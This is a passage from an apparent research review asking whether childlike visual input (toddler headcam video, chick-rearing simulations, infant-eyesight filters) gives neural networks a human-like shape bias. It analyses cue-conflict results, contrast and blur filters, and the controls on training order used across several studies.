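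Part of the difficulty may be that the speech often doesn't match what the camera clearly shows. An adult might say "ball" a few seconds before the ball comes into view, or while it takes up only a small part of a cluttered frame. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) extends CVCL to deal with this. Its system, BabyMind, cuts out likely objects from several frames around an utterance, links the cutouts that seem to show the same object over time, and matches the words to those objects as well as to the whole frame.

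BabyMind had to match a word to one of four pictures. It chose correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for CVCL. Accuracy improved most on things that are often small or partly hidden, such as baskets (from 29% to 42%) and feet (from 26% to 39%). It fell from 86% to 75% on balls, perhaps the clearest example of a category defined by shape. The results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

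*Objects Before Words* cites children's shape bias as one of its motives but does not test for it. The network that Tartaglini and colleagues tested chose by shape once the background was removed, so a network that separates objects from their surroundings might also choose by shape in ordinary scenes. It might equally learn to recognise each cut-out object by its texture. The method also relies on a ready-made segmentation program to cut out the objects, so finding a shape bias would not show that a child's video is enough by itself.

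### The tests that are missing

Only two published experiments appear to have tested shape against texture in networks trained conventionally on a child's headcam video. Tartaglini and colleagues used a triplet test, and Cai and colleagues used a cue-conflict test. Both experiments used recordings of the same child, S. The triplet test did not include an untrained network of the same design for comparison, and the cue-conflict test used a score that cannot distinguish a texture bias from many wrong answers.

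No one appears to have run such a test on a network trained on BabyView, although *EgoBabyVLM* trained two kinds of network on its video and speech. The newer sets of tests for networks trained on child data also omit the choice between shape and texture. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the vision tasks in a standard assessment of infants and toddlers, and it covers vocabulary, counting, memory and spatial details.

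This would be fairly easy to fix, because Orhan and Lake have released their trained networks. These include the same vision transformer trained by the same method on each SAYCam child's video, on adults' headcam video, on YouTube clips and on ImageNet. Running them and an untrained copy through the triplet test, with new shapes in random places, would show whether a child's video makes a network more sensitive to shape than other video does. Because there are three children, the test would also give a first idea of how much the result depends on which child wore the camera.

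## Does handling objects and seeing them from many views teach shape?

Seeing one object from many angles can teach a network to recognise it from new angles, but this does not by itself make the network prefer shape to colour. In the most detailed experiments so far, networks trained on head-camera video learned to group objects by shape only when the researchers also made colour an unreliable clue. Those experiments did not test texture, which, like colour, stays with an object from view to view.

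### What linked views reward

A toddler who turns a cup over sees very different views of one object in quick succession. A network can learn from such a series without labels, because frames recorded close together usually show the same object. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) call this slowness learning. As with the episode method used on SAYCam, the network has to learn whatever changes slowly.

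One version adapts SimCLR, which normally matches two altered copies of one photograph. The matching pair is now two video frames from nearly the same moment. For each frame, the training program calculates how strongly the network's embeddings single out the true partner from the other frames in the batch:

probability of the true partner = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all candidates)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the frame and a candidate, and τ is a constant the researchers choose. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability.

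Suppose the frame is a side view of a red cup, the candidates are a front view of the same cup, a blue ball and a green shoe, and τ is 0.5. A network that responds only to colour gives the front view a similarity of 1 and the others 0, so it assigns the front view a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. The handle is hidden from the front, so a network that responds only to outline might give the front view a similarity of 0.7 and the others 0, for a probability of 67%. In this example, linking views rewards colour more than shape. But if the training program first turns one picture of the cup grey, the colour network gives all three candidates the same similarity and its probability falls to 33%, while the outline network's stays at 67%.

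In *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023), Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues trained networks on first-person videos of people handling objects, teaching them to give different views of the same object similar embeddings. This improved accuracy on several image classification tasks, whether the views were close together or far apart. However, better accuracy does not show that the networks relied on shape.

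### How toddlers hold things

Toddlers spend between a third and a half of their waking time handling objects, and the views they get of those objects are not random. In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) gave 90 children aged 12 to 38 months up to four simple objects, one at a time, with no table to rest them on. A head camera recorded 232 bouts of handling, which lasted 16 seconds on average. The researchers took one frame per second, 3,664 in all, and coders rotated a computer model of the object until it matched each frame. For comparison, the researchers generated 8,000 random orientations.

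| Property of the view | Toddlers | Random orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Object's longest axis within 10° of a right angle to the line of sight | 37% | 17% |
| Longest axis within 10° of horizontal in the picture | 20% | 11% |
| Longest axis within 10° of vertical in the picture | 15% | 11% |
| Edges that run horizontally or vertically | 23% | 16% |

The random figures for the longest axis follow from geometry. A randomly pointing axis has a 17% chance (sin 10°) of lying within 10° of perpendicular to the line of sight. Within the picture, the axis can lie at any angle from vertical to horizontal, a range of 90°, and 10° is a ninth of that range.

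Toddlers therefore tended to hold an object level or upright, so that they saw its full length, and to turn it around its long axis. They saw the full length in 40% of views when they held the object in both hands, against 32% with one hand. David Marr and H. K. Nishihara argued in 1978 that such views are especially useful for working out three-dimensional shape, because the longest axis gives the viewer a fixed reference for the positions of the parts. Successive views might also be easier to combine if the axis stays still while the object turns.

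Pereira and colleagues chose simple, symmetrical objects that were likely to show the tendency. Their main statistical tests also treat frames from the same bout as independent, which exaggerates how certain the results are, though the difference between 37% and 17% is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much. They did not test whether the toddlers' views help anyone learn, but they predict that a similarly restricted set would teach three-dimensional shape more efficiently than a complete sample of views. If so, variety is useful only up to a point, and how the views are organised matters too.

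### Networks trained on what toddlers look at

*Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), by Sven Bambach, David Crandall, Linda Smith and Chen Yu, was an early comparison of toddlers' and adults' views as training data. According to *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning* (2019), toddlers and their parents wore head cameras while they played together, and the researchers trained one recognition network on the children's images and another on the parents'. Pereira and colleagues list this among the studies in which toddlers' images were better training data. Variety may be one reason, since Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu found in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) that infants attended to more diverse views of objects than their parents did.

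Bambach and colleagues trained their networks with labels, which toddlers mostly lack. Yu and colleagues used head-camera and eye-tracking recordings from the same project but trained networks without labels, by slowness learning. The recordings came from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers who played with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The toddlers' average age was 18 months. From each frame, the researchers cut a 14° by 14° patch of the visual field, centred on where the person was looking. They also cut patches from the middle of the frame, as if the eyes never moved, and from random places. After training a CNN on each set of patches, they fitted a linear probe to name the toys and tested it on recordings of other families.

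| Centre of the patch | Accuracy, toddlers' video | Accuracy, adults' video |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person was looking | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Middle of the frame | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Random place | 73.6% | 74.2% |

The overall difference between networks trained on toddlers' video and those trained on adults' video is too small to matter much. It was statistically reliable when the researchers trained a separate network on each person's recording, although that analysis included only 28 of the toddlers. The difference was clearer when the researchers varied how far apart in time two frames could be and still be treated as a match. Networks trained on toddlers' video did best at 1.5 seconds, while those trained on adults' video only got worse as the interval grew. Over longer intervals, adults were more likely to have moved on to another toy, so the training program matched two different toys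 as if they were one. Toddlers looked longer at the toys they were holding, which kept more of the pairs correct. The adults were playing with a small child, so they may look at objects differently on their own.

This is good evidence that handling objects produces useful visual input for learning to recognise those particular objects. It has little bearing on the shape bias, because the probe was trained and tested on the same 24 toys, and a network could pass by learning that one toy is yellow and another striped. Nobody tested these networks on new objects or on choices between shape and another property.

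### Chicks raised with a single object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they cannot do with a child. Chicks imprint on one of the first things they see and then try to stay near it. If two screens display different objects, the time a chick spends beside each screen therefore shows which object it takes to be familiar.

For *Newly Hatched Chicks Solve the Visual Binding Problem* (2014), Justin Wood raised chicks in white chambers where the only object they saw was animated on a screen. The object turned continuously and showed a different shape and colour on each of its two faces. The chicks could later tell an object with a purple circle and a yellow triangle from one with a purple triangle and a yellow circle. They had to remember which colour went with which shape to do this, but they did not have to prefer shape to colour.

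In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick walked to random places while looking at the object, and at each stop it moved its head in all directions for 9.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 80,000 pictures at ten per second, or a little over two hours of experience, and used them to train vision transformers with one, three, six or nine layers. Frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other counted as matching.

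The test used 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. The shape score is the average similarity between the embeddings of objects with the same shape, and the colour score is the average for objects with the same colour. Both scores measure similarity, whereas the percentages in a triplet test are shares of choices. Each transformer score below is an average over three training runs, with the shape score listed first.

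| Training | Transformer, 3 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Transformer, 9 layers | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| All views | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Jumps between places instead of walking | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
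| Jumps nearer and farther only | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Jumps from side to side only | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| All views, in shuffled order | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

Before training, every network grouped the objects by colour. After training on the full range of views, all the networks in the table grouped them by shape, although they had seen only one object in one room. Training therefore caused the shift. The one-layer transformer, which is not in the table, did not switch to shape.

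When the researchers restricted the views, the six- and nine-layer transformers lost their preference for colour without gaining one for shape. Both scores fell to about 0.2, perhaps because the networks treated all 16 objects as about equally different from one another. The three-layer transformer was less consistent, and its high shape score with side-to-side views was partly due to chance. When the researchers trained ten more copies on those views, only four developed a shape preference, compared with nine of ten trained on the full range of views.

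Pandey and colleagues conclude that learners come to perceive shape from diverse views linked in time. But the CNNs developed an equally strong preference for shape with restricted views, so varied views are not a general requirement for networks. CNNs may need less variety because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and so do not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each place. Learners with less built-in structure may still need varied views. The researchers think brains belong in that group, since transformers have matched chicks' successes and failures in object recognition better than CNNs have.

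Shuffling the frames prevented shape learning in both architectures. But shuffling probably did more than remove information about time. A frame's new neighbours would usually show quite different views, and the training program would still have treated them as a match. A fairer comparison would pair each frame with an altered copy of itself, as ordinary SimCLR does. The researchers did try two other methods that don't use time, and the resulting networks still relied largely on colour. Those methods also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much matching frames close in time contributed.

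### Removing colour from the training pictures

Different views cannot by themselves explain why the networks stopped relying on colour, because a purple circle stays purple as the chick walks around it. But the training program also shifted the colours of 80% of the frames and turned 20% grey, and it blurred, cropped and mirrored some.

Pandey and colleagues tested these alterations one at a time on head-camera video from graduate students going about their day. They also tried an artificial retina that kept colour in a small circle at the centre of each picture and made the rest grey. The table shows the nine-layer transformer's results, again averaged over three runs.

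| Change to the training frames | Shape score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Blur | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Cropping | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Mirroring | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Turning frames grey | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Shifting the colours | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Retina with colour in 0.2% of the picture | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Retina with colour in 0.7% of the picture | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Retina with colour in 2.8% of the picture | 0.02 | 0.97 |

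When the colours were left unchanged, training on hours of moving, first-person video left the network as colour-based as before. The researchers found the same pattern with two more collections of adults' video. They did not repeat this test with the chick's views, but a room with one brightly coloured object probably would not make colour less useful. The restricted-view results show that altering the colours alone was not enough for most of the transformers either. The larger ones apparently needed unreliable colour to stop grouping by colour and varied views to start grouping by shape.

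The researchers argue that human eyes naturally substitute for these alterations, since the cells that detect colour are densest at the centre of the retina. But their simulation exaggerates the effect. Only one simulated retina that kept any colour produced a clear shape preference, and it was almost entirely grey, whereas people have some colour vision well away from the centre of gaze. It is also not very surprising that a network trained on nearly colourless pictures doesn't group things by colour.

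A more realistic version of the retina added blur towards the edges and centred its coloured region on whatever was moving most. With it, the three-layer transformer favoured shape for two other sets of objects, but for the original 16 objects the two scores tied at 0.44. None of these retinas matured during training, whereas Cai and colleagues combined object-centred video with blur and colour that changed in stages.

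The results provide even less evidence about texture. A zebra's stripes remain visible when the image is turned grey or the animal is seen from another side. The test objects differed only in shape and colour, so a network that passed could still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The experiments also don't show that shape bias depends on childlike views, because networks trained on the adults' video also classified by shape once the colours were altered.

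### Chicks raised with line drawings

In experiments reported in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024), chicks raised with line drawings learned shape less well than chicks raised with shaded objects. This is the opposite of what one might expect if surfaces distract a learner from shape. One group grew up with an animated object that had an ordinary shaded surface, and another with a line drawing of it. After a week, each chick had to choose between its own object and an unfamiliar one, both shown in the style it knew.

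All 11 chicks raised with the surfaced object recognised it from new angles. The 12 raised with the line drawing performed no better than chance as a group, despite more than 100 hours with it, and only four of them recognised it when tested individually against chance. In a second experiment, the object turned through a full circle, but seeing it from all sides did not help the chicks raised with the drawing. Only one of those ten recognised it, compared with all ten raised with the surfaced version.

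The line drawings had also attracted the chicks less strongly, which could have lowered their scores. A third experiment addressed this with flat red shapes, either filled in or outlined. Chicks stayed equally close to both kinds, but 8 of 12 recognised the filled shapes and only 1 of 10 recognised the outlines. Wood and Wood acknowledge that some chicks might have seen the difference and had no preference, but it is not obvious why outlines alone would have that effect.

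A likely explanation is that edges are easier to learn when they mark a change between surfaces. Shading on a solid object also shifts as the object turns, which gives more information about its form. Making colour unreliable therefore differs from removing surfaces, because a learner may need surfaces to discover shape.

The chick experiments offer less support for a shape bias than the simulations suggest. According to Wood and Wood, colour is one of the most distinctive features chicks learn when they imprint. No chick in these experiments had to choose between an object of the familiar shape and one of the familiar colour, so the experiments did not measure whether chicks shift from colour to shape as the networks do.

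### Many views, many objects or many categories

Fifty pictures can show one cup from fifty angles, fifty different cups, or fifty kinds of object. Training data can vary a lot in one of these ways and little in the others, and a network can learn something different from each kind of variety.

Seeing a cup from many views shows a learner which changes in appearance leave the object the same, and this helps the learner recognise it from new angles. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 35 chicks that had seen one object turn through only 60° recognised it from 11 new ranges of angles, and networks trained on simulated views from the same chambers learned to do so too. But the object's shape and surface appeared together in every view, so neither the chicks nor the networks could learn from those views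 whether shape or surface matters when a new object matches only one of them.

Cups vary in colour and pattern but have a similar overall shape, so seeing many different ones separates shape from colour and pattern. A learner without labels still has to discover that a red cup and a striped one belong together. Slowness learning helps if a child puts one down and picks up the other straight away, but it would link a cup and a spoon handled that way just as readily. Hearing both cups called "cup" is a more dependable clue. In the naming experiments with 17-month-olds, children who played with same-shaped toys learned a shape rule for new things only when they also heard names for the toys.

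A child also needs several categories to learn that rule, and Kemp and colleagues' model did best with many categories and few examples of each. Infants, by contrast, see a few things over and over. Smith and Slone report that about 80% of the faces in infants' head-camera images during the first year belong to just three people. They ask how a lot of experience with a few things could prepare a child to learn quickly about all the rare ones.

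One-year-olds immediately extend common categories to new examples. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) propose that seeing the same individual objects repeatedly makes this possible. That would explain how a child who knows one cup very well recognises another. But it would be a first-order generalisation about cups, and would not lead the child to extend a new word such as "dax" by shape.

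To test the link between handling and the shape bias more directly, researchers could record toddlers playing with objects that have the same shape but different textures. They could train one network to match views of the same object, and another to also match views of different objects with the same shape. A triplet test with new shapes and textures would show whether seeing many views of each object is enough to produce a shape bias, or whether training also has to link objects with different textures.

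## Does imitating infants' immature eyesight produce a shape bias?

A training schedule that imitates the slow development of human eyesight can give a network a strong shape bias, but blur, the best-known feature of infants' vision, seems to contribute little. In the experiments with the largest effect, most of the gain came from a filter that imitates infants' poor sensitivity to contrast. Another team used blur and faded colours without a contrast filter and found small gains or none.

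### Blur by itself

Newborns typically have an acuity below 20/600, so they must be within 20 feet of something to see the detail an adult with normal eyesight can see from 600 feet. According to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), acuity improves to the adult standard of 20/20 over the first few years. Blurred vision encourages the brain to combine information over larger areas, which might help children learn the overall shape of objects. Several teams have therefore trained networks on images that start blurred and later become sharp.

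The effects on shape were mostly modest. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) write in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that networks whose training included a blurred stage coped better with distorted pictures but remained far from a human level of shape bias. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong's blur-trained networks did not make very human mistakes either. On a scale where 0 means two observers agree on which pictures they get wrong no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly, people average 0.43 with one another. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Jang and Tong's networks stayed well below 0.2 with people, only slightly above ordinary networks. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang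 and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result: a progression of inputs modelled on infancy made a network process shape in a more global, human-like way.

Alessandro Achille and colleagues found that blurring the pictures early in training permanently reduced a network's performance. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* responds that continuous deprivation may reduce accuracy, while blur that clears up may be necessary for robust learning. This does not fully account for the finding, because Achille and colleagues also removed the blur after the early part of training.

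Blur probably does so little for shape bias partly because it leaves texture useful. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial pictures that combined four shapes with four textures. The label was always the shape, but each shape usually came with the same texture, so a network could get most answers right from texture alone. When the two cues conflicted in test pictures, a small CNN trained this way gave the shape's label only 5.6% of the time and the texture's label 87.9% of the time. When the early training pictures paired shapes with textures at random, these figures became 81.2% and 10.2%, and accuracy on pictures without a conflict barely changed. Degrading the early pictures while texture still predicted the label worked less well than making texture unreliable. Similarly, a zebra's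 stripes look fainter in a blurred photograph, but they still identify a zebra as long as they are visible.

### Three filters from birth to age 25

Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how people's acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity change between birth and the age of 25. They fitted a smooth curve to each and used the curves to filter a network's training pictures. Training starts with pictures filtered to match a newborn's eyesight, and the simulated age rises by a fixed number of months with every epoch (one pass through the training set). They call this schedule a developmental visual diet (DVD). All the tests use unfiltered pictures.

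To imitate poor acuity, they blur each picture by an amount σ, measured in pixels, which sets how far each point spreads into its surroundings:

σ = (4 × 20/600 × w) / (100 × x)

Here w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the acuity as a fraction. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula simplifies to σ = 0.299 / x. Vision of 20/600 gives a σ of about 9.0, which leaves only large patches of light and dark. At 20/100, σ is 1.5, and at 20/20 it is 0.3, which is hardly any blur. The formula assumes that the object fills 15 degrees of the visual field, like a 16-centimetre toy seen from 60 centimetres away. If the object filled less of the visual field, the same eyesight would blur its picture more.

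The contrast filter treats a picture as a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark, some broad and some fine, each with its own strength, or power. It splits the picture into these patterns, deletes those with a power below a threshold, and puts the rest back together. The threshold is

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is people's contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two numbers are settings that the researchers chose. β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast it falls.

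In one version of the schedule, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is 0 at birth, the filter deletes every pattern with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest pattern's power. If C has risen to 0.6 a few years later, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.0001, so the filter deletes only patterns with less than 1/25,000 of that power. After 150 months, t/λ is greater than 1 and lowers the threshold further. Once C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the filter leaves the picture unchanged.

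Blur suppresses fine patterns, even strong ones, while the contrast filter deletes weak patterns of any size. In practice, the two affect many of the same patterns, because the fine patterns in ordinary photographs tend to be weak.

The colour filter mixes each picture with a grey copy of itself:

filtered picture = (1 − S) × grey picture + S × colour picture

S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. If a pixel has a red value of 200 in the colour picture and 100 in the grey one, its red value is 125 when S is 0.25.

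### The effect on shape bias

Lu and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with many combinations of settings on mini-ecoset, a set of 280,000 labelled photographs. Settings that gave a stronger shape bias tended to lower accuracy, so they picked three versions: one that favoured recognition performance (DVD-P), one that favoured shape bias (DVD-S) and one that balanced the two (DVD-B). They then trained the same versions on the full ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

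| Training | Months per epoch | β | λ | Cue-conflict score, mini-ecoset | Cue-conflict score, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 32% | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 73% | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 82% | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 94% | 90% |

For comparison, adults score about 96% and children aged four to six score 88%. The ordinary network classified 63.0% of ecoset's test photographs correctly. DVD-P did slightly better, at 65.0%, while DVD-B lost 4.3 percentage points.

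DVD-S, the network with the slowest simulated visual development, had the strongest shape bias. All the networks trained for 300 epochs. At one month per epoch, DVD-S reached a simulated age of 25 only at the end of training, while DVD-B reached it after 150 epochs and DVD-P after 75.

A network's cue-conflict score can rise merely because it stops recognising textures, but DVD-B also gave a growing share of shape answers as it trained. A technique that maps which parts of a picture influence an answer showed that DVD-B used patches spread over the object, while the ordinary network relied more on small patches or the background.

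DVD-B's shape bias was already strong at a simulated age of 20 months, and Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who choose by shape at around age two. The match in timing means little, because the researchers decided how many months an epoch stands for, and DVD-B reached 20 months after ten passes through its photographs. More interestingly, the bias lasted once the pictures had become clear and the network could have learned to use texture.

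### Contrast matters more than blur

To separate the three filters, Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of them, using DVD-B's settings.

| Filters used in training | Cue-conflict score |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast made by far the largest difference. The gain from acuity may not be real, since each figure comes from a single training run and, in another of the paper's analyses, the ordinary network's score averaged about 43% over training.

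The researchers attribute the result to the filter deleting weak patterns, which removes texture and keeps much of the object's form. When they separated broad patterns by strength, the strong ones preserved the object's overall structure, while the weak ones looked like texture with little coherent shape. The filter's exact design seems not to matter much. The researchers got similar results with a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one, and with a version in which sensitivity varied with the fineness of the pattern, as it does in real infants.

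Another possible explanation is that the contrast filter stays on longer than the blur, because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. If acuity became normal at age three, the blur would end after only 18 of DVD-B's 300 epochs, and the network would have the rest of its training to learn textures from sharp pictures. Lu and colleagues did not test a blur that lasted as long as the contrast filter, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the filter's type from that of its duration.

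Results from Wolff and colleagues suggest that the duration of blur matters. They blurred the test pictures without changing the training. With a σ of 2.5 pixels, the cue-conflict score of a large CLIP transformer rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80% with a σ of 3. Blur is very effective while it is present, and its weak effect in training probably means that networks learn to use texture after the blur is removed.

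Their result also shows how much the cue-conflict score depends on fine detail. A network will score highly if anything keeps it from using such detail, even something unrelated to infancy. Lu and colleagues' networks took the test with sharp pictures, so they must have learned to give fine detail less weight, a change that Wolff and colleagues' filter does not produce in a network. But this change doesn't necessarily mean that a network has become good at recognising whole shapes, and the CLIP network's accuracy across 17 sets of altered pictures fell from 78% to 72% when it lost the fine detail.

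### Shapes hidden in scenes

A harder test uses 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the shape of something else, such as a teapot. The hidden teapot has no real spout or handle for a network to recognise, so the test gives better evidence of sensitivity to overall shape than the cue-conflict test does. Lu and colleagues counted how often a network classified the pictures as the hidden shape and how often as the scene.

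An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and DVD-S, trained on ImageNet, did so in 36.2%. DVD-S also identified the scene much less often, in 20.1% of the pictures compared with roughly 60% for most other networks. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted with other textures identified the shape in only 14.3%, even though this training raises cue-conflict scores a good deal.

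The result for DVD-S is impressive, although it still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes. The milder DVD-P, which kept its accuracy, named only 16.4% of them, slightly fewer than the 17.1% for a large vision transformer with ordinary training. A network can also do well on this test in a fairly simple way. Hidden shapes like these are easier to see if you squint, and a network that has learned to rely on strong, broad patterns of light and dark is doing something similar.

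Lu and colleagues report that DVD-S beat several large models that handle both text and images, including GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%). Newer models have since replaced these, and the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers say they told the models to look for the shape, but the prompt printed in the paper only asks them to classify the picture as one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a model that named the scene had followed the instruction.

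### How much of this is infant vision?

This experiment changed only the simulated eyesight. The networks still learned from photographs that adults took and labelled, not from a toddler's views or vocabulary, so a childlike set of objects cannot explain the result. Labels do not seem to be essential, because DVD-B also raised the shape bias of networks that learned without them, by SimCLR and a related method called BYOL.

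It is less certain that the filtered photographs resemble what infants see. The filter sets its threshold relative to the strongest pattern in each picture, and β and λ do not come from measurements of infants. Lu and colleagues call their method an approximate abstraction, not an exact copy of an infant's perceptual world. Infants also tend to look at different things than the photographs show. Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* describes head-camera recordings in which young infants find simple, high-contrast sights all around them, such as lights and ceiling corners. The filter would probably delete less from such a scene than from a detailed photograph of a market, so it may remove more texture from the networks' training pictures than poor contrast sensitivity removes from what a baby sees.

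A filter also models only the information that the eyes deliver. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) put small networks behind filters for different ages and let them learn over a simulated first year. At the newborn stage, the network's internal responses contained no usable information about a toy's position, although a network trained directly on the same filtered input could account for 57% of the variation in position. An immature brain may therefore use much less information than immature eyes deliver. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, put their filters in front of a full-sized ResNet-50.

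Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings (four values for the months per epoch, four for β and three for λ) and looked at shape bias when they picked their three versions. Some of the high scores on mini-ecoset could therefore result from that selection. All three versions follow the same human curves, yet their scores on ecoset range from 70% to 90%, so the human data evidently do not determine how strong the effect should be.

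The researchers did apply the chosen settings to ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, and the scores on ecoset were within four percentage points of those on mini-ecoset. DVD-B's settings also substantially raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including transformers. This is good evidence that the settings work for more than one network and one collection of photographs. But all of these checks used the same cue-conflict pictures. The main test on new material is therefore the hidden shapes, where only the strongest version clearly stood out.

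### Does the order matter?

If early poor vision lays a foundation for later learning, filtered pictures should help more at the beginning of training than at random times. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling DVD-B's schedule, so that the network saw the same range of filters but a newborn's version of the pictures might follow a teenager's. From a simulated age of 20 months onwards, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher cue-conflict score than the shuffled one. It also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers, especially in the middle and later parts of training.

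These results are averages over three runs of each schedule, so they are more reliable than most of the paper's comparisons. The researchers plot the curves but don't state the scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 34% to 83% depends on the order of training and how much would come from mixing in filtered pictures at random.

It is not surprising that the order of training data can matter. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports experiments in which early training on one kind of data changed how well a network could later fit another kind. Larger networks were less affected, so an effect of order in a ResNet-50 might be weaker in a much bigger model.

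Cai and colleagues ran a wider range of controls on order. Their networks learned without labels from videos that each circle a single object. Blur and colour change in stages instead of smoothly. Blur starts at a σ of 4 pixels and falls to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, while colours start at 20% to 36% of full strength and end at 84% to 100%. Both changes take place over 30 epochs. The first stage lasts ten epochs because infants' eyesight changes fastest early on and the researchers wanted each later stage to be shorter. The full version also uses slowness learning, which matches neighbouring frames of a video.

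The researchers measured how many errors a network made on noisy, blurred or otherwise damaged pictures, as a percentage of the errors made by AlexNet. For a SimCLR ResNet trained with the colour schedule alone, the results were:

| Order of the colour stages | Errors relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Grey to colourful | 84.8% |
| Shuffled | 87.3% |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| Colourful to grey | 94.1% |

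The natural order did best, but its lead over the shuffled order was only 2.5 percentage points. The reversed schedule is not an entirely fair comparison, because it ended with nearly grey pictures, so the network's most recent training was the least like the coloured pictures in the test. Its poor result may be due to how training ended as much as to how it began.

The exact timing of the stages seems to matter less than their order. When Cai and colleagues made all the stages equally long, a SimCLR transformer's accuracy on undamaged pictures changed by 0.2 percentage points with the colour schedule, 0.4 with the blur schedule and 2.0 with both.

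None of these controls measured shape bias, and a network can get better at recognising degraded images without relying more on shape. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the acuity filter made networks more resistant to some kinds of blur but barely changed their cue-conflict score.

### Small gains on a child's own video

Cai and colleagues tested for shape bias in networks trained on SAYCam video from the child S. They trained these networks to match neighbouring frames, using the staged schedule for 30 epochs and conventional training for the next 70. The table compares the shape bias they reported for these networks with that of the conventionally trained networks and of networks trained on the stages in shuffled order.

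| Network | Conventional | Staged, natural order | Staged, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 19.8% | 29.1% | 21.1% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 41.1% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| DINO, ViT | 19.1% | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 19.3% | 24.0% | 21.7% |

These scores differ from ordinary cue-conflict scores, and a low score could reflect either a texture bias or many wrong answers. But the three networks in each row share a denominator, so a higher score within a row means more shape answers, and a network cannot raise its score just by giving fewer texture answers.

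On this reading, the staged schedule increased the number of shape answers by nearly half for the SimCLR transformer, by about a tenth for the SimCLR ResNet, and hardly at all for the DINO transformer. Only the SimCLR transformer's gain is clearly larger than the variation between its three training runs. The paper's significance tests cover errors on damaged pictures, not shape bias. Even real gains may not come from imitating infant eyesight, because the staged networks, unlike the conventional ones, also learned to match neighbouring frames.

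The natural order beat the shuffled one for all four networks, a more consistent advantage than it had over conventional training. But shuffling sometimes damaged learning in general, and a network that recognises fewer objects will also tend to give fewer shape answers. The shuffled DINO ResNet recognised only 43.5% of ordinary SAYCam frames, compared with 52.6% for the conventional network and 59.9% for the one trained in the natural order.

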